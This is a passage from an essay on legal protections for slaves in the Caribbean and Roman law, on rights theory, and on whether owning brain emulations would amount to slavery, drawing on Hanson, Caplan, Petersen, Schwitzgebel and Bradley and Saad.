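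The immediate result was a setback for reform, because ministers became more cautious and West Indian planters blamed the missionaries. A court martial sentenced one missionary, John Smith, to death for encouraging the revolt, and he died in prison in February 1824. His death greatly helped the antislavery campaign in Britain, because many churchgoers who had paid little attention to the flogging of slaves were outraged by what colonists had done to a clergyman.

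Jamaica's revolt of December 1831 is the clearest case. Ward found that the estates that rebelled had usually lost fewer slaves than average through escapes and criminal convictions beforehand, which suggests that harsher treatment did not cause the revolt. He concludes that slaves rose because news from Britain led them to think they were already free, and that Baptist congregations gave them a way to organise. About 500 slaves died in the suppression. Parliament voted for abolition in 1833, partly to prevent another revolt.

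On balance, British regulation probably hastened abolition, mostly because its failures were public. The Protectors' returns gave abolitionists figures that owners could not disown, and the assemblies' obstruction persuaded many moderates that gradual reform would never work. By 1830 antislavery leaders were demanding immediate emancipation. If the colonies had complied promptly, Parliament might well have let slavery continue longer.

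### Apprenticeship, 1834–1838

The Abolition Act paid owners £20 million and required most of their slaves to keep working for them. From 1 August 1834, only children under six were fully free, about 91,000 of the 667,000 slaves whom officials had counted in the British Caribbean. Everyone else became an "apprentice" and had to work without wages for the former owner for up to 45 hours a week. The Act set the term at six years for field workers and four for others.

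In some respects this was the strongest welfare regime any slaveholding empire had tried. Employers could no longer flog anyone on their own authority. Britain sent out paid magistrates, most of them strangers to the colonies, to settle disputes. The 45-hour limit was half what South Carolina had allowed in summer.

Employers soon found ways around the law. Many gave apprentices only the legal minimum and stopped providing things that slaves had received by custom, such as salt fish, cooks for the field gangs, and time for mothers to nurse their babies. Magistrates who had to travel constantly often depended on planters for meals and beds. Magistrates could send apprentices to local workhouses, where drivers illegally flogged women on the treadmill. Apprentices could buy out the rest of their term, but local justices who owned estates helped set the price, which was often very high.

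Supporters of apprenticeship argued that slaves needed time to prepare for freedom. Antigua's assembly skipped apprenticeship and freed everyone in 1834, and its sugar industry survived. Apprenticeship therefore looks like four years of unnecessary delay in the other colonies. British campaigners publicised the workhouse floggings, and the colonial legislatures ended apprenticeship for everyone on 1 August 1838, two years early for field workers.

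Most freed people at first stayed on the plantations. Higman finds that many looked for more flexible work on the same estates, and left in large numbers only when planters tried to make housing depend on labour. But families withdrew women and young children from the cane fields wherever they could afford to. Under slavery, officials had classed more than 80 per cent of the whole population as workers, including children as young as six.

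## The difference between being protected and having rights

The law can require an owner to provide for a slave without giving the slave a right he can use. Article 22 of the Code Noir specified how much food an owner in Martinique had to provide, but a slave who did not get it could neither sue his owner nor look for another. After 1838, a freed cane cutter in Jamaica could sue an employer who withheld his wages, or look for another employer.

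### To whom the owner owed the bread

Lawyers use the word "right" for several different things. The American law professor Hohfeld complained about this in *Some Fundamental Legal Conceptions as Applied in Judicial Reasoning* (1913) and sorted the meanings into four pairs. Each pair describes a single legal relation from each party's side.

| One person has | The other person has | An example from slavery |
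|---|---|---|
| A claim-right | A duty | A slave trader can demand the price of a slave, and the planter who bought him must pay. |
| A privilege | A "no-right" | A master may whip his slave, and the slave cannot demand that he stop. |
| A power | A liability | An owner can sell a slave, who then has a new master whether he likes it or not. |
| An immunity | A disability | A Cuban slave has fixed the price of her freedom, and later owners cannot raise it. |

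"Liability" here does not mean a debt. It means that somebody else can change a person's legal position.

A claim-right belongs to whoever is owed the corresponding duty. Article 22 required owners in the French colonies to give their slaves bread, but they owed this duty to the crown, because the crown could demand that they fulfil it, excuse them from it, and collect the money if a court fined them. The royal prosecutor brought cases, the king could pardon offenders, as he did in 1785, and fines such as Mainguy's went to the king.

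In *The Nature and Value of Rights* (1970), the philosopher Joel Feinberg finds the same structure in Thomas Hobbes's theory of government. Hobbes's sovereign has a duty to treat his subjects well, but he owes it to God, so he can harm his subjects without wronging them. Feinberg compares this to a duty to look after somebody else's property, which we owe to the owner and not to the property. The Code Noir was odder still, because the planter owed a third party the duty to feed a slave whom the planter himself owned.

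Article 26 arguably gave slaves a very small power. Under it, the prosecutor was to proceed once a slave had reported his master, so the slave's report may have given the prosecutor a duty to act. But the prosecutor also owed that duty to the king, and a slave whom he ignored could not enforce it.

Some philosophers would say that slaves still had a right to the bread. Under the interest theory of rights, people owe a duty to a being if lawmakers imposed that duty to protect the being's interests for its own sake. *Towards a Theory of Legal Animal Rights* (Stucki 2020) applies this theory to animal welfare laws. The Code Noir offers only weak support for a right on this theory, because the officials who planned it mainly wanted to stop hungry slaves from stealing. Under the rival will theory, a right is a choice that the law respects, so slaves had no right to the bread, because they could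 neither enforce the duty to provide it nor waive it.

Roman law was just as ambiguous. When Antoninus Pius ordered an inquiry into the slaves of Julius Sabinus, he said that relief from starvation and cruelty was in the interest of masters. Watson points out in *Rights of Slaves and Other Owned-Animals* that the ruling does not mention the slaves' own well-being. But it refers to slaves who "rightly complain", as if an owner could wrong them.

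Later emperors took much of this protection back. In 329 Constantine ruled out criminal investigations of masters whose slaves died after a beating meant as punishment. In 376 his successors ordered judges to burn slaves who accused their masters, along with the written accusation, unless the charge was treason. Although a government can repeal anybody's rights, these protections had always depended on what masters and the state needed, so an emperor who saw those needs differently had little reason to keep them.

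### Three changes to one ration

Suppose a planter in Martinique gives one of his slaves two loaves a week instead of three. Over a year he withholds 52 loaves, or about 64 kilograms of bread. The table shows how the man's position would improve if the law gave him a claim, then a power to enforce it, and finally a power to leave. Each row adds to the one above it.

| What the law gives the slave | What he can do about the missing bread | What the planter can still do |
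|---|---|---|
| Protection only | Tell the prosecutor | Persuade the prosecutor to drop the matter |
| A claim to the bread | Receive the bread or its price, if somebody sues for him | Hope that nobody sues |
| A power to enforce the claim | Sue the planter himself | Punish him in ways that no law covers |
| A power to leave | Go, without having to prove anything | Offer him better terms |

If the slave who went hungry had a legal claim, his master would owe him the 52 loaves. But a claim against an owner helps a slave only if he can own what he wins. In the French colonies he could not, because article 28 gave a master everything his slave received. If a court had awarded the slave the price of the bread, the money would have belonged to the planter who paid it.

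A power to enforce lets the slave start the case. When he files a suit, he changes other people's legal positions, because the judge must hear the case and the planter must answer it. He also needs to be able to give evidence, but French law did not let him testify against his master.

The drawback of this power is that people can normally give up a claim, as a creditor can forgive a debt, so a planter could threaten his slave into "forgiving" the 52 loaves. For the same reason, many minimum-wage laws do not let workers sign away their pay. A sensible ration law would therefore let the slave sue but still let the prosecutor bring charges. Feinberg notes that when criminal penalties back a claim, the person who owes the duty must still obey the law even if the claim's holder has released him.

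A slave with the power to leave does not have to prove that any bread was missing. If he leaves, the planter loses his labour whatever a judge thinks. Coartación gave some Cuban slaves a slow and expensive version of this power. A slave too ill to walk would have needed the third loaf more, and the power to leave is only useful to someone who has somewhere to go. The philosopher Philip Pettit makes the same point about modern jobs in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*, an interview with Mounk. Finding new work is costly and a dismissal looks bad, so an employer can push workers around without much fear that they will quit.

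A worker who could leave whenever he liked would hardly be a slave. That may be why planters in Demerara and Louisiana fought self-purchase so hard.

### A kind world and a kind master

Feinberg's imaginary country of Nowheresville suggests what would still be missing if every owner delivered all three loaves. Its people are at least as benevolent as real people, feel bound by duties, obey the law and reward good service, but none of them has rights. A servant who does excellent work is grateful for any reward he gets, but if none comes he does not complain, because he has no idea that anything was due to him. People still make contracts, but they owe performance to some outside authority rather than to each other.

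Feinberg thinks Nowheresville lacks the activity of claiming. Being able to demand something as one's due lets a person look others in the eye, and he thinks this is necessary for a minimum of self-respect. Pomona College's *Claims and self-respect*, a set of notes for a philosophy class, raises the good objection that people in Nowheresville might be able to criticise bad treatment without claiming anything, and that this might be enough for self-respect.

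The slaves who complained in Berbice complicate both positions. They had no standing in court, yet they told the Fiscal quite precisely what food, clothing and rest they thought their owners owed them. They evidently had the idea of a right without getting it from the law. Feinberg's argument is therefore better at showing what is wrong with a world where nobody thinks in terms of rights than at showing what a legal right adds for someone who already does. For those slaves, lacking a legal right meant in practice that an official could dismiss their claims as insolence.

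In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) says that one person dominates another in a choice if he can interfere in it more or less at will. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, lying about it or credibly threatening to do any of these. His standard example, which goes back to Rome, is a slave with a gentle and gullible master. The slave does almost anything he likes, but only because the master lets him, so he is still unfree. This objection to the kind owner does not depend on self-respect. A person can be dominated without knowing it, and on this account even an emulation that wanted to serve would be unfree.

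Slaves had practical reasons to worry about even a kind master's power, because he could die or go bankrupt. After Thomas Jones died, for example, Lydia ended up at the yearly hiring auctions.

Critics object that on Pettit's definition everybody is always dominated, since enough neighbours acting together could interfere with anyone. That seems right, but a slave's position was much worse, because one man could interfere alone and the law would help him. Pettit treats domination as a matter of degree. He asks whether people have enough protection to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A ration law that officials enforced would therefore have reduced domination a little, by taking away the owner's power to starve people, though he could still sell them.

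Niko Kolodny, another philosopher, thinks the greater evil is subordination, or standing below someone in a hierarchy. As Pettit reads him, this happens only if the master uses or welcomes his greater power, or the slave submits to it. So a master who sincerely wanted no such power might not subordinate a slave who refused to defer to him. Pettit's idea is more useful for judging a law, because the legislature decides what an owner may do, while the owner's attitude can change at any time and ends when he dies.

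### Social death

The sociologist Orlando Patterson thought property law did not capture what was distinctive about slavery. Sports clubs buy and sell players, but nobody calls the players slaves. In *Slavery and Social Death* (1982), which compares slavery across dozens of societies, he defined it as "the permanent, violent domination of natally alienated and generally dishonored persons".

"Natally alienated" means cut off from the claims that other people have by birth. Slaves had parents, children and ancestors, and often loved them deeply, but no one else had to respect those ties. A father could not keep his daughter on the estate, and she could inherit nothing from him. Patterson called this social death because, to the rest of society, the slave existed only through his master.

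A slave's dishonour could be part of the law. In *State v. Caesar*, an 1849 North Carolina case that Watson quotes, Justice Pearson explained that a white man who killed someone after receiving a slight blow might be guilty only of manslaughter. A slave who killed a white man after the same blow would be guilty of murder, because the slave, "accustomed as he is to constant humiliation", had less excuse for losing his temper. Yet Pearson was arguing for leniency towards a slave who had killed a white man while defending a friend.

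The historian Vincent Brown warns against treating social death as a description of how slaves lived. They buried their dead with ceremony, raised families and built communities, and much of their politics was a fight to keep these things. Patterson's idea works better as an account of what masters and courts refused to recognise. Article 22's ration kept a man alive to work, but it could not supply that recognition or give him any say in where his children lived.

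### An argument against welfare floors for property

These accounts suggest an argument against protecting a being with a welfare floor while leaving it as property:

1. Owners sometimes gain by breaking a welfare floor.
2. An owner who gains by breaking it will keep to it only if somebody can make him.
3. A being that is property cannot make him, because it has no claim against its owner and no standing to enforce one.
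4. Officials who act in its place will nearly always favour the owner, because they have to weigh his property right against the interests of a thing he owns.
5. A welfare floor will therefore nearly always fail such a being when its owner gains by breaking it.

Owners sometimes gain by withholding what their workers need. A planter saved money when he withheld food, and any loss came later, when the enslaved worker weakened.

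It is less certain that owners will comply only if forced. Some owners fed enslaved people properly out of habit, religion or concern for their reputation, and Pettit allows that social norms can restrain the powerful where the law does not. But norms help only if the right people hold them, and Nicolas Lejeune's neighbours thought it their duty to defend him.

Slaves under the Code Noir could not enforce their protections, but this was not true of everyone held as property. In Spanish Cuba, slaves sued for their freedom and for a change of owner while they were still property. Hohfeld's scheme allows this, since a legislature can take one power from an owner and leave him the rest. However, Cuban slaves got much more from the courts when they sought freedom than when they sought better treatment, which suggests that the right to sue is not enough to secure minimum standards of treatment.

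### Weighing an owner against his property

The argument depends most on what officials will do, and its main defender on this point is the American law professor Gary Francione. Most laws on cruelty to animals forbid only "unnecessary" suffering, so a judge has to weigh the animal's interest against the owner's. *Animals as Property* (Francione 1996) calls this weighing an illusion, because the owner has a legal right to use his property and the law treats the animal as a means to his ends. Judges take it for granted that cattle may be raised for beef, and ask only whether the treatment serves that use. In practice, the law then forbids only pain that benefits nobody, which a sensible owner would mostly avoid anyway.

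Francione draws directly on slavery in his argument for animal rights. He writes that American slaves were both persons and property on paper, but that in practice the law put all their interests below their owners'. His website, Abolitionist Approach, says the impossibility of balancing a slave's interests against an owner's is "precisely why" the law failed to protect slaves. *Some brief comments on animal rights* (Francione, 2020) concludes that animals need, above all, the right not to be property.

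The Berbice records partly fit Francione's claim. In the megass case, the Protector fined the manager for the double punishment but not for the 18-hour days. The long days produced sugar and the punishment didn't, so the ruling is close to what Francione would predict. But "nearly always" is too strong if it means that owners won nearly every case, since slaves won something in roughly three out of ten complaints to the Fiscal.

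*Ford v. Wiley* (1889), which Francione cites, also counts against him. The English court held that sawing the horns off grown cattle was illegal cruelty, even though it raised their price. Francione quotes Lord Coleridge, a judge in the case, who said that a painful procedure may be necessary if an animal needs it to be fit for its ordinary use. Francione then suggests that the law will accept dehorning cattle on this basis. British farmers may now remove horns, but they generally have to use an anaesthetic.

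In *Political Ideology and the Legal Status of Animals*, the political scientist Robert Garner offers a more general reply, which is that animals are property in both Britain and the United States, but British law protects them better. Britain, for example, had banned veal crates and stalls too narrow for a sow to turn round in, while American farmers could still use veal crates. He attributes the difference to public opinion, the strength of the farming lobby and American reluctance to interfere with property. Ending ownership doesn't guarantee safety either, since people hunt wild animals even though nobody owns most of them.

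Francione could answer that the ban on veal crates is a step away from property status. He says that a law which forbids a practice, whatever the owner would gain from it, begins to take the animal out of the category of property, whereas a law that merely enlarges a cage does not. But if every law that works counts as such a step, no evidence could show that property status and good protection are compatible. Garner's comparison seems to show at least that lawmakers can protect property against its owner when enough voters care. Slaves in the colonies had to wait for voters in Britain to care, because the colonial voters were largely their owners.

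### Inspectors, and rights that stay on paper

Inspectors can also do better than the argument assumes. Official vets oversee slaughter in English abattoirs, and since 2018 operators have had to install cameras wherever there are live animals, so inspectors don't have to wait for a complaint. The Protector in Berbice, by contrast, had no duty to visit estates and relied on books that the managers wrote.

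However, the owner can accept the rule that a vet enforces in an abattoir because he still gets his meat. Stucki notes that many animal protections are like this. The law may protect an animal's interest in a painless death while ignoring its interest in not dying. Protection has a worse record where it would cost the owner more. *Sentience and Intrinsic Worth as a Pluralist Foundation for Fundamental Animal Rights* describes welfare laws as failing to protect most animals from routine ill-treatment.

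Rights can also fail to protect the people who hold them. Garner mentions the Soviet constitution, which listed generous rights that citizens could not rely on, and Stucki points out that courts cannot enforce some human rights. Under slavery, Valentina's right to buy her freedom did not stop her owner from bribing the appraisers. After 1834, apprentices in Jamaica were no longer property, but drivers still flogged women on the treadmill.

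These cases show that a right was not enough on its own, but they do not show that slaves didn't need one. Valentina eventually won because she could bring a case. A slave whose ration depended on the prosecutor's goodwill had nothing to appeal if the prosecutor failed to act.

### What a guardian owes

A child of four cannot sue anyone on their own, and neither can some adults with severe dementia, yet the law often protects them well. They hold rights that a guardian exercises for them. If a tenant stops paying rent on a house that a child has inherited, the guardian sues and the money belongs to the child. Feinberg allows for this when he says that only you "or your representative" can claim your right.

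Garner extends the point to criminal law. The victim of a robbery does not prosecute the robber either. A public prosecutor does, and nobody concludes that the victim has no rights. But a free victim can also sue for his losses, give evidence and vote against a government that tolerates robbery, and he does not have to go home with the robber afterward.

*State v. Mann* shows the difference between a ward and a slave. Neither Elizabeth Jones nor Lydia could act for herself, and Josiah Small made decisions about both. But as Elizabeth's guardian, he had to make all of those decisions for Elizabeth's benefit, because Lydia was part of the property he managed for her. So the money from hiring Lydia out belonged to Elizabeth, as did the claim against Mann. Nobody had a duty to find out what Lydia wanted, and she might well have wanted never to go to another hiring auction.

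A guardian has a duty to act for the ward, and a court can remove him or make him repay any losses he causes her. He does not own the ward's labour, so he gains nothing by overworking her. Most slave codes provided neither safeguard. The Code Noir told leaseholders to behave like good fathers but let them keep the crop. Ruffin refused to compare masters to parents largely because masters held their power for their own profit.

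Parenthood has not always met this standard. English and American fathers long had a legal right to their young children's earnings, and some sent them to work in mills. Guardians also steal from elderly wards when courts do not check their accounts. Guardianship works only as well as it is supervised, and it works worst when the person in charge can profit from the ward.

The Protectors of Slaves came closest to being guardians, particularly after 1830. But they answered to the crown, and one man in Berbice was responsible for about 20,000 people, whose labour still belonged to someone else. If a guardian found his ward working 15 hours a day for a man she feared, he would try to get her out, whereas a Protector could usually only ask the man to follow the rules.

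Guardianship also assumes that the ward cannot make her own decisions, but most adult slaves could make theirs. Valentina worked out how each price would change her monthly rent, and she did not need anybody to understand her interests for her. An emulated translator could presumably instruct a lawyer just as well, so a guardian would only make up for an incapacity that the law had created.

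## How far an owned emulation resembles a slave

An emulated translator could manage her own affairs as capably as the woman whose brain was scanned to create her. Whether owning her would be slavery depends on what else she would have in common with the people the slave codes governed.

In *The Future of Slavery*, Robin Hanson treats control over a person's pain, actions and income as three separate property rights, and calls someone a slave when another person owns all three. An owned emulation with a human mind would fit this definition. The table compares such an emulation with slaves in the colonies on these points and several others.

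| Feature | Slaves under the codes | An owned emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Mind | Human, as lawmakers knew | Human in its abilities, but people would dispute whether she is conscious |
| Sale and hire | Owners sold, mortgaged and rented people | An owner could sell or lease the file and every running copy |
| Pain | Owners could whip, within limits that officials seldom enforced | An owner or host could cause pain or isolation without leaving a scar |
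| Way out | Flight, or self-purchase where the law allowed it | None, unless another host agrees to run her |
| Earnings | The owner's by law, though many slaves kept market money | The owner's |
| Origin | Capture, or birth to an enslaved mother | The scan of a volunteer, then copying |
| Family and standing | A racial caste, with few family ties that the law respected | No caste and no broken ties at the start |
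| Replacement | The price of a person | Almost nothing |
| Wishes | Owners could threaten or reward | An owner might one day edit them |

The emulation would find it harder to escape than a slave did. Gallez's slaves in Berbice could flee into the forest. An emulation cannot run without hardware and electricity, so she could escape only if somebody with a suitable computer took her in. Her owner could then start a saved copy in her place.

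Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, follow an imaginary emulation called Emma from the laboratory to the market. Her makers erase her memories, trick her into thinking she has escaped, and sell her labour without paying her. Like a slave under the Code Noir, she cannot own property or make a binding contract. She is a blend of thousands of volunteers' brains, so she has no single original, but her legal position would be the same as the translator's. Bradley and Saad offer Emma as an illustration and do not predict that a typical emulation would live like this.

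The translator would start with some advantages over a captive on a slave ship. She would speak the language, know something of the law, and remember a family who might want to see her. Nobody would have spent generations teaching the public to despise her kind. But these advantages could weaken. If her owner paused her for forty years, most of the people she loved might be dead when he restarted her. If he ran a thousand copies, all of them would remember the same daughter. Contempt can also grow, as the greater weight on race in Louisiana's 1724 code suggests.

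### Doubt about consciousness

Planters who called slaves brutes still gave them complicated orders and testified at their trials, which suggests they knew that slaves had minds. But an emulation's owner could honestly doubt that the emulation felt anything. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues in *AI and Consciousness* (2026) that companies will have made thousands or millions of disputably conscious AI systems before anyone knows whether they are conscious.

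Emulations have a better claim to consciousness than most software, because they reproduce the workings of a brain that was conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be reasonable to give at least a 50 per cent chance that Emma, an emulation, is conscious and has moral interests. They think it would be unreasonable, on current evidence, to give less than a 1 per cent chance that her interests matter as much as a human's.

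Giving full rights to a being who may not be a person can harm humans. In *Debatable AI Persons*, Schwitzgebel imagines AI systems that are 15 per cent likely to be persons. A rescuer who treated them as full equals would have to save two of them and let one human die. If he instead wanted to maximise the expected number of persons saved, he would let the human die only if he could save at least seven AI systems.

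Legislators unsure whether emulations are conscious would be tempted to give them minimum welfare protections but no rights, because refraining from tormenting a being that might feel pain requires much less sacrifice than granting it rights. Slaves fared badly with only such protections.

### Whether the original can consent for the copy

The first emulations would probably come from volunteers. Because scanning currently destroys the brain, the first people scanned must either expect decent treatment for their emulations or die against their will, as Hanson points out in *Caplan Debate Status*.

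Suppose the translator signed a contract before her death that gave a company permanent ownership of any emulation of her. The company could argue that the emulation is the same woman keeping her word, because she remembers signing and had the same reasons for it. If so, the contract binds her only as far as it would bind a living person. Modern courts will not enforce a contract of self-enslavement, and even a volunteer in a medical trial can withdraw. If the emulation is a new person, she has signed nothing, and the contract is more like a mother signing away her child. Slave law had a similar effect when it made a child's status follow the mother's.

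A shorter bargain, modeled on indenture, might be defensible. An original might promise three years of her emulation's work to repay the cost of the scan. The emulation would need a chance to confirm or refuse the bargain once she was running and knew what the work was like. The contract would also have to count the years as she experienced them rather than by the calendar.

Even if every volunteer chose freely, a thief could copy one stolen file to supply as many workers as a fleet of slave ships. Hanson concedes that if the law allowed slavery, copies of a single productive emulation could fill a whole slave sector.

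An owner might also argue that the emulation owes her existence to him. A planter could have said the same to children born into slavery on his estate. Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015), in *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, argue that people who create a being with a humanlike mind would probably have additional duties to it.

### Caplan and Hanson on whether owners would enslave emulations

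Hanson's 2016 book *The Age of Em* imagines an economy in which emulations, or "ems", do nearly all the work. Caplan, in *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, asked why employers would not copy the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with little personal life, and drive them with the threat of pain. Hanson said he could not find the reasoning behind this, so Caplan set it out in five steps:

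1. Most people would not see emulations as human, so legal systems would not either.
2. At the start, humans would choose which brains to copy and what circumstances the copies found themselves in.
3. Leaving morality and law aside, an employer's only selfish reason not to enslave workers is that he does not know how much they can do.
4. Copying removes that ignorance. He can threaten a few dozen copies with death, see what they achieve, and then demand as much from every other copy on pain of torture.
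5. Kind treatment would cost more and more as the economy grew, and docile emulations would not organise a rebellion, so human control would last.

Caplan concluded that a large majority of emulations would be "effectively slaves with little human personality". He thinks they would not really be conscious, so he considers this outcome great for humans and harmful to nobody.

An employer who doesn't know how much his workers can produce may set a quota too high and punish people who are already doing their best. Caplan's *The Age of Em*, a reply to the book of the same name, gives the example of an owner who threatens to execute every slave below the 90th percentile of output, and who would therefore have to kill nine-tenths of them.

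Hanson replied that full control is rarely the best way to use a skilled worker. He describes four arrangements. Under full control, an owner dictates each task and enforces it with pain, as in a silver mine or a cotton field. Under mixed control, the worker decides many of the details, is rarely punished and keeps some income, as many domestic and artisan slaves did. Under debt, she owes payments but mostly chooses her own job and home. Under ransom, she and her associates buy back the rights over her. Valentina, who paid her owner a monthly sum from her wages in Havana, lived somewhere between mixed control and debt.

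In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson explains why full control suits few jobs. A boss who can see every rower can whip whoever slackens. But a boss who knows only when the ship arrived cannot tell laziness from a headwind, so even severe punishments may not make the crew row harder.

In an invented example, careful work causes a translator 1 unit of discomfort per contract. Clients find a serious error in 10 per cent of her contracts if she is careful and in 15 per cent if she is not. For care to leave her no worse off than carelessness, the punishment for an error must be at least 1 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or 20 units. Even if she is always careful, she will be punished on one contract in ten, which averages 2 units per contract, twice the discomfort of the care itself. If her owner could observe her effort directly, a threat of slightly more than 1 unit would be enough, and he would never have to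 carry it out.

Such punishment would also cause the resentment and poor concentration that Fenoaltea thought made pain unsuitable for careful work. Caplan's test copies would not solve the monitoring problem, because they would show how good she is in general but not whether today's contract needed four hours or ten. Only the copy working on it would know that.

Caplan's main evidence is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who feared execution and built a bomb quickly. He argues that most research on motivation concerns workers who are free to quit, so it is a poor guide to those who are not. That criticism is fair, but the Soviet state also gave its leading bomb scientists houses, cars and prizes, so their case looks more like a mix of rewards and terror than like slavery on a cotton plantation.

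Hanson and Caplan also disagreed about docility. Hanson found no data on whether it made slaves more valuable. He reports that personality research links docility mainly to neuroticism, which lowers productivity at work, but also to agreeableness, which tends to raise it. Caplan answered that owners sent rebellious slaves to "breakers", which suggests they valued docility.

Owners in Caplan's scenario would find fast emulations hard to supervise, a problem planters did not have with their slaves. If the emulations ran 1,000 times as fast as people, an owner who checked on them once a day would leave them alone for 2.7 of their years. Peter McCluskey, who raised this problem in a comment on Caplan's five steps, compared such workers to sailors on the longest voyages of past centuries. The owner would need managers who ran as fast as the workers, and McCluskey expected those managers to sympathize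 with their staff. The record from Berbice gives less reason to expect sympathy, since the driver April, himself a slave, testified for his owner against other slaves.

Caplan has little evidence that the public would feel no sympathy for emulations. He expects people to treat them roughly as they treat video-game characters, and he cites episodes of *The Twilight Zone*. An emulation who could call her sister might be harder to ignore, though her owner could refuse to allow it.

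Hanson has the better argument about how to get skilled work done, but this does not show that owners would give up ownership. Caplan points out that a worker's power to quit strongly affects who gets the money. An owner could treat the translator kindly and still keep everything she earned. Hanson says that the harder it is to change jobs, the more a worker resembles a slave under mixed control. If he is right about incentives, most owned emulations would still be unfree but would live more like Valentina than like a cane cutter.

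Hanson thinks owning workers in complex jobs would add little, because slavery hurts motivation, and debt "should be good enough". A reader's comment on *The Future of Slavery* adds that an owner would have almost nothing left to take if copying drove free emulations' wages down almost to the cost of electricity and chips. That assumes anyone can copy a good emulated translator. A company that alone owned the best one could charge much more than it cost to run her, so it would have a strong reason to stop her from leaving.

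### When a replacement costs almost nothing

Cheap copying removes the owner's financial reason to make a worker last. In the earlier replacement-cost model, if a replacement costs nothing, harsh treatment yields 30 a year, compared with 20 for milder treatment.

A planter who lost an experienced enslaved foreman also lost years of knowledge about the estate. An emulation's owner could back her up every evening and, as long as he protected the file, never lose more than a day's learning, whatever he did to the running copy.

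Cheap copies might also make torture pointless. A commenter on Hanson's parable asked why employers would torture emulations when they could copy whichever ones did best. Emma's makers do something similar. They discover that she does office work best when she believes she has just woken from a nap after a nice vacation, so they keep returning her to such states, which means she never becomes exhausted but also never gets another holiday.

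Emma's makers also delete many copies, which Bradley and Saad count as destroying persons. A law that banned only causing pain would allow painless deletion. Plantation history is a poor guide here, because a planter who killed an enslaved worker lost her labour, while Emma's makers lose almost nothing by deleting a copy.

### Willing servants

An owner might avoid both cruelty and resistance if the emulation wanted to serve him. He could look for a willing person to emulate, as Caplan suggests, or edit an unwilling emulation.

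In *The ethics of robot servitude*, Petersen (2007) defends the related idea of designing willing servants from scratch. He accepts that enslaving a person is wrong whatever the person is made of, but says that someone is a slave only if they work against their will. Engineers might build a robot with human-level intelligence that loved the look and smell of clean laundry. In his view, the robot would not be a slave when washing clothes, because it would be doing what it wanted, like a retriever fetching a stick.

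Petersen argues in *Designing People to Serve* that a laundry robot loses nothing by not having a sculptor's richer life, because a robot with a sculptor's desires would have been a different individual. He thinks making the laundry robot adds a worthwhile life to the world, even if better lives are possible. If a servant changed its mind, he would not force it to serve. He admits that he sometimes still feels that something about his conclusion is "ethically fishy".

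Petersen's defence does not cover editing a person who already exists. He calls it "uncontroversially wrong" to give such a person servile desires that she would have rejected. An emulated translator begins with her original's wishes, so an edit that made her love unpaid work seems to be what he condemns. If she is still the same woman after the edit, the company has brainwashed her. The company might reply that running the edited file created a new person, but then her original's contract could not bind her.

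Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020), in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, object even to servants that engineers design from scratch. Their example is a talking cow from the novelist Douglas Adams, which offers itself to diners as steak and takes offence when one orders salad. They argue that its makers gave it a mind equal to the diners' but left it unable to see that its life mattered as much as theirs. They want any AI with human moral status to appreciate its own worth, and to have enough time and experience to reconsider the values its makers gave it.

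To show why time matters, Schwitzgebel and Garza compare two space probes that gladly fly into the Sun to gather data. Engineers built one to want this from its first moment. The other grew up, went to school and chose the mission, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think its choice is more fully its own. An unedited emulation is more like the second probe, since her wishes come from a real childhood and career. If Caplan's employers copied a contented workaholic, the copy's willingness to work would be more authentic than an engineered servant's.

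Even if an emulation were content, that would not justify owning her, because contented people change their minds. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, describes a man who has cleaned up a university cafeteria since the 1980s and enjoys it. He chooses the job again each day by staying. An emulation who could not leave would not have that choice, and outsiders could not easily tell whether she was content or resigned. Schwitzgebel concedes that he probably cannot persuade classical utilitarians, who would see a world of delighted servants as one with much pleasure and little suffering.

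Bradley and Saad add that Emma's makers have to train her to love service, because they cannot simply write that love into her at the outset. Any consent she gives therefore comes after much of the treatment it is supposed to justify. They also say that wages would not settle the matter. If the company paid the market rate into an account she could not readily use, for work she could not refuse, she would be like a slave whose owner gave him money, better off but still exploited.

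Bales (2024) argues in *Against Willing Servitude* that designing such servants would violate their autonomy. *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019), by Bartek Chomanski, instead criticizes the makers, who would, according to Schwitzgebel's summary, be showing the vice of manipulativeness.

Editing an emulation would also destroy evidence. Quamy opened his complaint to the Fiscal of Berbice with a show of obedience and then listed his grievances. An owner able to edit Quamy's mind could have removed the grievances and kept the obedience.

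### Machines that nobody owes anything

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson would avoid these problems by not building such minds. The title of her 2010 essay *Robots Should Be Slaves* is misleading, because by "slaves" she means "servants you own" and explicitly not people you own. She argues that a robot can be a servant without being a person, and that engineers should build robots that nobody owes anything to.

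This advice is sensible for a dishwashing robot, but nobody could follow it when making a faithful emulation, because the method copies whatever made the original a person. Leaving parts out would not easily solve the problem. For example, Bradley and Saad expect that disabling Emma's pain centre would impair her ability to function.

Bryson's argument is therefore a reason not to make emulations for work at all. Mark Bahner, another of Caplan's readers, made a similar point on commercial grounds in 2016, when he predicted computer-driven cars instead of emulated drivers. AI has since advanced much faster than brain emulation, so there may be little demand for an emulated translator by the time anyone can make one. But people might still want emulations for other reasons, such as outliving their bodies, and whoever controlled the files could then put those emulations to work.

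### Whether the comparison belittles slavery

Many people will find it insulting to compare people whom traders kidnapped and planters tortured with software that does not exist, especially if the history is careless. In *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, Hansen (2016) corrected several statements in Hanson's survey. Hanson had put slaves at about 10 per cent of the population of the American South, but they were at least 25 per cent in Tennessee and as much as 57 per cent in South Carolina.

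Hanson had also called "the sex story" overrated, because white men fathered only 1–2 per cent of slave babies. Hansen replied that nobody knows the true figure. As many as 10 per cent of former slaves interviewed by African Americans said their father was white. He added that even 1 or 2 per cent could mean that a fairly large share of owners had fathered a child with an enslaved woman.

Hanson writes that full control seems the main reason to dislike slavery. But his three property rights do not easily capture a mother's loss of her children, or the contempt that freed people faced after abolition. Judging an emulation's position only by her pain, actions and income would miss similar harms.

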